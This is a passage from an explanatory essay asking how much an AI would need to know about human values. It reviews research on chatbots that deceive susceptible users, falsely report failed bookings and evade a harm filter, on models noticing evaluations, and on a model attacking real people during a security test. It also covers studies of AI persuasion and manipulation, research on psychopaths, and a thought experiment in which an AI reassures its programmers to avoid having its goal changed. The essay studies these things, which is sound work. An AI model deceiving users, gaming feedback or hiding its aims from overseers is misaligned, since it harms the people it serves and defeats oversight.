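In another experiment, the two groups' profiles and first messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. A mistake led only to a poor rating, so the chatbot had less reason to be careful than an agent that could be shut down after a single objection.

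The researchers also tested a chatbot whose booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It didn't need to learn how users might discover the failure, because nothing in the short conversation would reveal it. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. A simple explanation is that the filter removed the lies but missed some of the subtler conversations, so training continued to reward those. This doesn't require the chatbot to have worked out what the filter would remove.

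All of these users were simulated, and real people may be harder to classify. Williams and colleagues also expect paid raters to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about individual raters and can learn only what works on most of them.

More recent evidence concerns whether models notice that people may be watching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

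At most, this shows part of the second kind of knowledge, since a model that suspects a test has some idea that people may examine what it does. It doesn't show that the model knows what they would object to, what they would do or why, or that it hid anything. A model might mention a possible test simply because the situation looks artificial, and then act as it would have anyway.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to showing an effect on behavior. It found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice by the model. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little or nothing about how those choices changed. If the model had consistently avoided what its testers would dislike only when it suspected a test, that would be evidence that it knew their objections. The 43 percent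 figure can't show this because it doesn't include how the choices changed.

A model can also know that people would object and not use that knowledge. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, an earlier Anthropic model called Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. While carrying out the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It could easily have worked out from its answer to the direct question that the targets would object. An agent that wanted to hide its actions could make the same kind of mistake and fail to hide something that it would have known to hide if anyone had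 asked.

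## Experiments on persuasion with and without knowledge of the target

An AI trying to win a voter's support could first ask what she cares about, or it could start arguing without asking. Researchers have measured how much this knowledge matters by controlling what a persuader knows about the person it is talking to.

### A game in which telling everything loses

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test for *planning theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone believes and wants and use that knowledge to change what they do. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The proposals differ in how they affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while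 the target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes. The persuader can choose which facts to disclose but can't make any up.

Suppose the target likes safety, development speed and trust equally. It scores each proposal by adding 1 for each of these that the proposal increases and subtracting 1 for each that it reduces. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know that A speeds up development, that B speeds up development and increases trust, or that C reduces safety.

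| Proposal | Score at first | After the facts about A and C | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. It switches to A if it learns only the facts about A and C, but to B if it learns everything. Every game has this structure, so a persuader who discloses all the facts always loses. A persuader who disclosed six facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win about 7.5 percent of the time.

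The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the *revealed* version of the game, but had to ask in the *hidden* version. The target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal with the highest score, so rhetoric had no effect on it. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of its revealed games, but in hidden games it did not do significantly better than the researchers' chance baseline of 10 percent. The 124 human players won 22 percent of revealed games and 29 percent of hidden ones.

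### The same game with people as targets

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model, o3, and then replaced the bot with people. In their second experiment, with 152 participants, the researchers told targets what to value and paid them for choosing accordingly. In the third, with 79 participants, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

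| Target | Persuader | Wins with values hidden | Wins with values revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% of about 200 games | 65% of about 200 games |
| Bot | People | 29% of 202 | 22% of 199 |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |
| Person with their own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |

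With human targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders in every comparison, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the targets' values.

o3 won about half of its hidden games against role-players, even though it asked them an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts, and found that o3 would have won only 2 percent of those games. People are more cooperative than the bot, which explains part of the difference. They volunteer what they want, for instance by asking which option is best for the environment. They also seem willing to go along with a persuader when it makes no difference to them, whereas the bot stuck with its first choice whenever two proposals tied. The role-players' choices were never worse for them than the bot's would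 have been. In the third experiment, o3 could also try to change what people valued. In one conversation it seems to have argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without a causal model of their minds, though they accept that it may have failed against the bot for other reasons, such as poor planning over several steps. In the revealed games, where o3 was given a list of what the bot liked and knew, it worked out what to disclose far more reliably than people did. It was weak at finding these things out for itself. In the hidden games, it could have learned them by asking the bot, but mostly didn't. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts.

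The third experiment also suggests that knowing people's values can help a great deal, since o3 won 43 percent of games without that knowledge and 94 percent with it. But the second figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games they collected, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values in their survey answers, and the difference is no longer significant under looser exclusion rules. The values also covered only whether a person liked, disliked or was indifferent to each of three things, which is a very small part of anyone's current preferences.

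### What personal details add to a political conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

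The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. Another trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine more facts, such as age, gender and party. The third used a separate model, given all of this information, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

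Changing the model's instructions made more difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. These two strategies seem to depend most on understanding the listener, but the models may have carried them out badly.

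Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalization as evidence that people respond to arguments in fairly similar ways. Suppose an argument about taxes moves half of a town by 10 points and the other half by 8, and an argument about jobs does the reverse. Giving everyone the tax argument moves the town by 9 points on average, and giving each person the better argument moves it by 10. If the figures were 16 and 2, the tax argument would still move the town by 9 points on average, but matching arguments to people would move it by 16.

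There are at least two other explanations. One is that people do differ a lot, but the models couldn't tell from a few facts who would respond to what. The other is that even a model without personal details had some knowledge to work with. It had learned a good deal in training about what people in general find convincing, and because participants wrote back several times, it could learn what mattered to them as they talked. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a model gains from having certain details in advance, rather than the full difference between understanding someone and knowing nothing about them.

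### Why other studies find more from tailoring

Some studies report clearer benefits from tailoring. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT match messages, including advertisements, political appeals and health advice, to people's personality traits or political ideology. People found the matched messages significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and the matching also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) counts debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues among the studies in which tailoring helped. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 has outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person.

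Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. Matz and colleagues often asked people how persuasive a message was, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much opinions changed. Someone can think a message is well targeted to people like her and still not change her mind. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave.

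Knowing the reader in advance may help more with a written message than in a conversation, because a written message has to be right the first time. When a model with personal details beats human debaters, that result alone doesn't show how much the details helped, because the model may be better at arguing even without them.

Small studies also can't detect small gains. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison needs about 34,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. With 300 people in each group, the gain would have to be about 4.6 points. If researchers are more likely to publish positive results, published small studies will tend to overstate the effect of tailoring.

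Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, donation appeals aimed at the wrong demographic group did worse than generic ones. Suppose a well-aimed message gains 2 points over a generic one and a badly aimed message loses 3. Tailoring then helps on average only if the persuader aims correctly more than 60 percent of the time. An AI with a poor model of Ruth might persuade her better by treating her as an average voter.

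### Using more arguments instead of knowing the person

Newer models are better at persuasion, apparently because they write so much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

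The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In most of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

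One possible reason is that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that would move them. Suppose there are ten arguments for selling the park, and each resident would respond to exactly one of them. An AI that picks three at random has a 30 percent chance of including the right one for Ruth. If it makes all ten, it is certain to include it, and never needs to know which one it was. (The results fit other explanations equally well. For instance, people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.)

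This works only if the other nine arguments do no harm. In MindGames, an extra fact could make the bot choose proposal B, so the persuader had to know what the bot valued. People in ordinary political conversations seem more forgiving of arguments that don't interest them. How much an AI needs to know about someone's values therefore depends on how easily it could say something that backfires. The AI behind the developer can safely list every benefit of a data center, but it has to know to avoid the subject of drainage.

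The strategies that change people's opinions most aren't always the best at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies tested, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures let the model choose among all the others during the conversation, and raised signing by 23.7 points.

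Since every strategy worked fairly well, a model could get many signatures without knowing which strategy suited a particular person. It would gain more from knowing who already supported the cause, because the effect on signing was concentrated among those people. A single question can usually identify them. The researchers also warn that comparisons of personalized and generic messages may not carry over from opinions to behavior, so the 0.43 points are weak evidence of how much personal details would help an AI get people to act.

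### Manipulative tactics

A persuader might need to know more about people to exploit their fears and weaknesses than to give them arguments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how well such tactics work. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Others talked with a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions. A third group read cards that favored one side.

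In the policy conversations, at least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8 percent of replies from the other. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions on policy, or got them to sign a petition or give money. The instructions to manipulate did make people more likely to become surer of an investment they already favored, and to switch from one supplement to the other.

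Policy conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that vilified other people were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model might turn to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The study also didn't test whether the model chose tactics to suit the person. An appeal to guilt might work very well on someone who feels she has neglected her neighbors but irritate everyone else, and an average would hide the difference.

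Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An AI that had learned what works in one country would have to learn again in another, but it could do so by watching which attempts succeed, without finding out why people differ.

### What a test of sustained steering would need

Together, the trials are good evidence that an AI can shift a group's average opinion while knowing little about what its members value. That might be enough to win a close vote on the park, but it might not be if the decision lay with one council member who had already made up her mind, because an average over thousands of strangers is a poor guide to what would persuade her.

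The conversations were also short, and most participants had little to lose by changing their minds. In the trial with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked the same people again 5 to 10 months later. An AI that needed a lasting change would have to persuade people repeatedly and respond to whatever they had heard or begun to suspect in the meantime.

A few studies have followed people for longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were still present about two weeks later, but it studied only 47 people. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides records of 770 Italians who each discussed one topic with a chatbot in four sessions over four weeks. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations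 or had details from a survey. Repeated contact had more effect than personalization on how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it, although personalization did affect how they sought advice and what they shared. These chatbots weren't trying to steer anyone toward a hidden goal, so the study doesn't show how much the same details would help one that was.

A better test would randomly vary how much the AI is told about each participant. One version could get only a record of the participant's past actions. Another could also be told what the participant says they want, and a third how they tend to react to unwelcome facts. A fourth could be told what similar people had concluded after a weekend of deliberation. The researchers would have to track what each version learned from the conversations, because the least informed one might catch up within days.

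Participants would need to spend several months on a decision that matters to them, such as whether to change jobs, with friends free to argue against the AI. Some facts should be able to weaken the AI's case if it mentions them, as in MindGames. The researchers would record what participants did and ask them a year later whether they were glad they did it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm in such a test, so the AI would have to argue for options that were about equally good for the participants. This rules out a trial in which an AI spends months talking someone into something she would hate if she understood it. The closest evidence on that comes from cases in which people have done it to other people.

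## What psychopaths and skilled manipulators understand about values

Some people deceive and exploit others for years without seeming to care how it affects their victims. Psychologists associate this behavior with *psychopathy*, a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, lying, callousness, lack of guilt and poor impulse control. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 1 to 4.5 percent of adults and 10 to 35 percent of offenders and prisoners are psychopaths.

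Psychopaths are the closest human example of a predictor that learns about people to serve its own goals. By reputation, they read people well enough to use them but feel little for them. If they know as much as anyone else about what others value, then people can learn this without caring. If they know less, it matters whether they had no use for the knowledge or couldn't acquire it.

### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

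Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what someone else thinks or feels, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind. A con man on the phone to a widow needs cognitive empathy to recognize that she is afraid of running out of money. If he also had affective empathy, her fear would make him uncomfortable, and he might hang up.

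In prisons, psychologists usually measure psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person for 60 to 90 minutes, reads their file, and scores 20 traits as 0, 1 or 2. Researchers commonly count someone who scores at least 30 out of 40 as a psychopath, though some use a cutoff of 25 or 26. Some traits concern how a person treats others, and some concern impulsiveness and crime, so two people can reach the same score in different ways. Studies of the general public use questionnaires and treat psychopathy as a matter of degree.

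Many people assume that psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy and lack only the affective kind. *Dissecting empathy*, by Lockwood and colleagues, found this pattern in 110 members of the public. According to a summary in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, people with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but were no worse at taking others' perspectives. People with more autistic traits showed the reverse.

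Larger reviews contradict this and each other. Song and colleagues combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, who looked only at people assessed with versions of the Hare checklist. Of the 1,672 results in 66 studies, only 11 percent showed a statistically significant link between psychopathy and either kind of empathy. They concluded that there is little evidence that psychopaths lack empathy.

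Counting significant results can't rule out a weak link, because in a sample of 60 people a true correlation of 0.1 would be significant only about 12 percent of the time. But Larsen and colleagues found that significant results were rarer in the studies best able to detect a link, which suggests that some of the positive findings are flukes. Neither review gives any reason to think that psychopaths read people better than others do.

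### Moral rules and conventional rules

Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths make the same distinction between conventional and moral rules. He studied a small sample of psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder, and found that they tended to treat both kinds of rule alike. Blair argued that because they don't empathize with victims, they don't see that a victim's suffering is itself a reason not to hurt someone.

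Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the patients made an odd mistake in saying that even conventional rules hold no matter what anyone says. If they had understood only conventional rules, they should have said that hitting is fine when someone in charge allows it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so they would get out sooner. If so, they overdid it, since someone with a really good model of ordinary moral judgment would have known that a law-abiding person sees nothing wrong with breaking a dress code with permission.

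In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked which ones. This removed the incentive to call everything wrong. Offenders' intelligence predicted how well they did, but their total psychopathy scores did not. Levy notes, however, that offenders who scored high on psychopathy's emotional traits, such as callousness, did somewhat worse.

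Levy also objects that Blair asked patients what they themselves thought was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders what most people would think was wrong. An anthropologist could do well on the second kind of test in a culture whose morality she rejects. This is a good objection if the question is whether psychopaths have moral beliefs. But an indifferent predictor only needs to know what other people will condemn, and the offenders knew this, at least for familiar acts and with a hint about how many to pick.

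### Dilemmas and accidents

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands (*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, 2010). In one pair of dilemmas, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by flipping a switch that diverts it toward one person, or by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. All three groups were more willing to cause harm in cases like the switch than in cases like the bridge, and the groups did not differ significantly.

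The title is stronger than this result can support. Comparing 14 people with 35 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The researchers also asked "Would you" do it, which measures what people would choose rather than what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a French study of students, found that students with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they would choose but not in what they judged to be right. Dilemmas about killing may also be the wrong test, because *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy affects judgments about causing emotional distress, which standard dilemmas don't isolate.

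Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, found a more specific difference. They gave 48 short stories to 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 prisoners with low scores. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labeled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. Other versions varied whether Grace believed the powder was poison and whether it was. The prisoners rated what she did from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable):

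| What happened | Prisoners with low scores | Psychopathic prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| She meant harm and caused it | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| She meant harm but caused none | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| She caused harm by accident | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| She neither meant nor caused harm | 6.02 | 6.17 |

The groups differed only on accidents. Most people blame Grace a little simply because her friend died. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopaths are less affected by the victim's suffering and so judge mainly by what Grace intended. Judging this way gives ordinary answers when her intention is bad or nobody gets hurt, so a test without accidents would miss the difference.

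The psychopaths' answers are arguably more reasonable, since Grace did nothing wrong on purpose. But if they assumed everyone judges as they do, they would underestimate how harshly a jury might treat her. The study doesn't show whether they would make that mistake, because they gave only their own opinions. The difference was barely statistically significant, though it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories.

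### What the combined studies show

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. More psychopathic people gave slightly less typical answers, with a correlation of 0.16 for moral dilemmas and 0.10 for questionnaires about moral reasoning. Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 2.6 percent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1 percent in answers to the questionnaires. Larsen cites this and other reviews as showing that little evidence supports the popular belief that psychopaths can't make moral judgments.

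Other researchers think the dilemmas hide a larger difference. Pushing the man off the bridge breaks a rule against killing, but it also saves the most lives. Someone who would push him may care about the five people, not care about the rule, or just be quick to act. Newer experiments separate these explanations by adding cases where following the rule also benefits the most people, or where following it requires acting. *Beyond Trolleyology* combines these experiments and reports a correlation of −0.45 between psychopathy and sensitivity to moral rules, which is close to what psychologists call a large effect. More psychopathic people were also slightly *less* sensitive to the number of people who benefit. In a passage reposted on Ethical Psychology, Luke and colleagues use results of this kind to dispute a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues, which covered only the traditional dilemmas.

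This could still be a difference in caring rather than in knowledge. *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* tested this by asking some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. If psychopathic people know society's standards but don't share them, psychopathy should affect only the first set of answers. But more psychopathic people were less sensitive to moral rules in their own judgments and also thought society was less sensitive to those rules.

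Of these studies, this one bears most directly on an indifferent AI, because it asked people to predict moral judgments they might not share. It suggests that people who care less about morality also know somewhat less about what others condemn. But the participants were online workers, and few were likely to be clinical psychopaths. They also had no particular reason to get society's answer right, so those who didn't care what others think may not have tried to work it out.

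### Considering others only when asked

Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) found evidence that psychopaths can take another person's perspective but often don't. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) describes the task they used. Prisoners looked at a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls and had to confirm how many dots either they or the figure could see. When there are two dots and one is behind the figure, most people are slower to say that the figure sees one, because their own view gets in the way. They are also slower to say that they themselves see two, because they can't help noticing that the figure sees one.

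Psychopathic prisoners showed the first kind of interference as much as other people did, but much less of the second. They took the figure's perspective accurately when the task required it. Medical Xpress (2018) reports Baskin-Sommers's explanation that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts, but only when they have a specific goal that requires it.

This looks like knowledge on demand in human beings, and it fails them if they don't realize when to ask. A con man who considers the widow's point of view only while he is planning what to say may not notice that she has begun to doubt him. (The task concerns only what someone can see, though, and the figure might simply draw attention to one wall, as an arrow would.)

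Imagining what someone else feels doesn't necessarily produce the usual emotional response. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 prisoners and found that imagining another person in pain did not evoke the usual empathic response in the highly psychopathic ones. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reviews some other studies in which psychopathic people correctly identified what others felt but showed unusual brain activity while doing so. They may have worked out the answers differently from other people, as an AI presumably would.

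### Whether manipulators succeed through insight

People who manipulate others a lot don't seem to be unusually good at understanding them. Psychologists call a cynical willingness to manipulate people *Machiavellianism* and measure it with a questionnaire. Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei compared people's Machiavellianism with their theory of mind in 2007 and found no correlation. In the review by Song and colleagues, the traits that went with the poorest theory of mind were the interpersonal and emotional ones, which include manipulativeness, rather than impulsiveness or criminality.

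These measures show how inclined people are to manipulate others, but not how often they succeed, and studies of prisoners mostly leave out people who were never caught. Still, someone could plausibly manipulate people successfully without much insight. Charm makes people willing to talk, and many will then say what they want. Persistence and looking for people who are easy to fool also help.

Suppose a fraudster calls 1,000 people a month and claims that their grandchild is in jail and needs $4,000. If one in 200 pays, he makes $20,000. He needs to know that grandparents love their grandchildren and panic when one is in danger, but he doesn't need to know anything about the five people who pay. If he instead spent a day studying each person, he might succeed with one in ten, which is 20 times his usual rate, but he could call only about 20 people a month and would make $8,000.

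An AI that could study all 1,000 people as thoroughly wouldn't face the same trade-off. It would succeed with 100 of them and make $400,000. The fraudster can also hang up and dial again after a failure, but an AI can't try again if its operators would shut it down after one clumsy attempt.

Even then, the AI would learn whom a grandmother loves, what frightens her and what would make her suspicious. In the park example's terms, these are current preferences, biases and informed objections. Whether she pays today does not depend on whether she would decide, after years of thought, that she had been too generous to her family.

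### Moral words in inverted commas

Philosophers have long discussed the *amoralist*, someone who knows the moral rules but is not moved by them. R. M. Hare suggested that an amoralist may use moral words in "inverted commas", so that "stealing is wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. Michael Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply color words correctly with the help of a device, and argued that the amoralist isn't really making moral judgments. Shaun Nichols replied that most people find it natural to say that a psychopath understands that hurting people is wrong and just doesn't care.

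Levy thinks that psychopaths may be amoralists of Hare's kind. To know that something is wrong, you have to believe it, and he predicts that psychopaths with no reason to make a good impression would deny that some moral rules apply to them. A later experiment fits this fairly well. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes how Samantha Fede and colleagues showed about 250 prisoners words such as "theft", "charity" and "euthanasia" and asked whether each was morally wrong. They didn't define "wrong", and they told the prisoners beforehand that there were no right answers. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores called more of the items "not wrong".

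Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, argues that psychopaths are missing some understanding as well as some feeling. Their moral judgments are close to everyone else's but have little to do with how they behave, so he concludes that they are deferring to what normal people think. If they understood other people's emotions normally, they should be able to copy those judgments almost perfectly and explain them. But in Blair's study they made mistakes, and their explanations were often only that an act was against the rules. Finlay's argument depends on the evidence that psychopaths make such mistakes, which later studies have weakened.

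He also allows for exceptions. Sam Vaknin, the subject of the documentary *I, Psychopath*, can reportedly give clinical analyses of other people's feelings. Finlay suggests that an intelligent and curious psychopath could become an expert on emotions he doesn't have by studying them indirectly. An AI trained on human writing learns about emotions in much the same way, from far more material than Vaknin had.

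To predict people, it is usually enough to use moral words in inverted commas, meaning only what those people call right or wrong. The AI behind the developer has to predict what the town will call a betrayal, but it doesn't have to agree. But someone in 1783 who used "wrong" only for whatever respectable Londoners condemned could have described their opinions about slavery accurately without foreseeing how much those opinions would change. He could also have asked what they would condemn if they thought about it for longer, but he would have needed a reason to ask.

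### How closely psychopaths resemble an indifferent AI

The analogy assumes that psychopaths know whatever is useful to them, so gaps in their knowledge show what an indifferent agent doesn't need to know. There is at least one reason to doubt this. Young and colleagues note that psychopathic offenders tend to overlook information that conflicts with what they are already inclined to do. In the story about Grace, they may have focused on her innocent intention and paid little attention to her friend's death. Such a gap would come from limited attention, and an AI without that limit might not have it.

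The other reason is that psychopaths are often bad at looking after themselves. Finlay points out that they tend to be impulsive and imprudent as well as callous, and suggests that they have trouble vividly imagining how anyone will feel, including themselves in the future. The agent in the argument about superintelligence steadily learns whatever helps it reach its goals, whereas a man who goes to prison for robbing a store on impulse has probably failed to learn many things that would have helped him.

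Psychopaths also have advantages that an AI may lack. They grew up among people who praised, punished and corrected them, and they feel at least some of the emotions that other people do. Someone who hates being cheated can guess that others hate it too, without caring about them. So psychopaths' understanding of people doesn't show that an agent with no emotions could understand them equally well. Tests of language models are better evidence on that question than any study of psychopaths.

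Some psychopaths also have some moral concern. In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) surveyed visitors to a research website and found that people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to regard traits such as honesty and kindness as important to who they are, but cared just as much as others about being logical or funny. Differences in their moral judgments did not explain this weaker *moral identity*, which supports the idea that someone can make ordinary moral judgments and still give them little weight. But these people differed from others in degree, while the AI in the argument doesn't care about people at all.

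Most importantly, researchers have tested psychopaths on questions people can already answer. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to hit a waiter or poison a friend on purpose, and ten years of reflection would change few minds about either. Even the dilemmas, on which people disagree, only test participants' immediate judgments. A psychopath could therefore answer every question as other people do and still not know what those people would come to value after thinking for longer.

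## How far the claim that AI would know exactly what we want survives

When people say that an AI would know exactly what we want, they may be making any of three claims.

The AI may know *what we meant* by an instruction. If the town council asks it to get the best price for the park, it knows the council doesn't mean for it to forge a bid from a rival developer. It may know *what would make us stop it*, such as the flood report reaching a reporter before the vote. Or it may know our *idealized values*, including what Ruth would think of the sale after ten years of reflection.

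An AI could know one of these things without the others. It might understand instructions perfectly and still misjudge which side effects would alarm people, because the instructions never mentioned those effects. *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug* defends vague talk of human values on the grounds that newcomers otherwise immediately start arguing about which values an AI should have. But the vagueness is harmful here because people take evidence for one of the three claims as evidence for another.

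### Which arguments need which knowledge

The skeptics said that a dangerous machine would understand what its makers meant. Others replied that it would know what they meant but not care.

The case for catastrophic risk requires only that an AI know what would make people stop it. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a story from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, which it does at first by making people happy. As it gets smarter, it proposes injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then thinks of making people's brains produce opiates instead. By now it can model the programmers' psychology "at least in a very crude fashion", and it foresees that they would change its goal if they saw where it was heading, so it behaves in a way that reassures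 them.

A crude model is enough because the AI needs to predict only one reaction. It doesn't need to know why the programmers object to drugs or what they think a good life is. An AI's ignorance of our idealized values is therefore not evidence that it would be safe.

People who want to use an AI's knowledge of human values need it to know more than it would need to predict and steer people. Soares once wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be hard. As Bensinger explains it, a programmer would find the part of the AI that models a person, find the person's preferences within that model, and connect them to the AI's own goals so that the AI pursues them. If the programmer connected what Ruth wants now, the AI would act on her ignorance of drainage. If the programmer connected the list of things she might try to stop, the AI would ignore every harm she would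 never notice. So the plan needs idealized values, or something near them.

People disagree about how close to exact an AI's knowledge of what we want must be. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that describing a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, might be simpler than describing everything people value. In the discussion that follows, Christiano considers an AI that asks people for instructions only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what they would say. He argues that its predictions can be imperfect as long as it avoids disasters, and that it doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to see that people don't want to die. He thinks a program trained to flag any instruction with a 1 percent chance of provoking a vigorous objection would catch most of the instructions that people would object to.

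Yudkowsky worries that an AI looking for approval would find a deadly proposal that people would approve by mistake. To rule that out, Christiano's AI would have to predict what people would say if they understood the proposal. Predicting these informed objections is much easier than predicting idealized values, but it still goes well beyond what an AI must predict to avoid being stopped, since people don't stop an AI over a harm they haven't noticed.

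### Whether GPT-4 already supplied a value function

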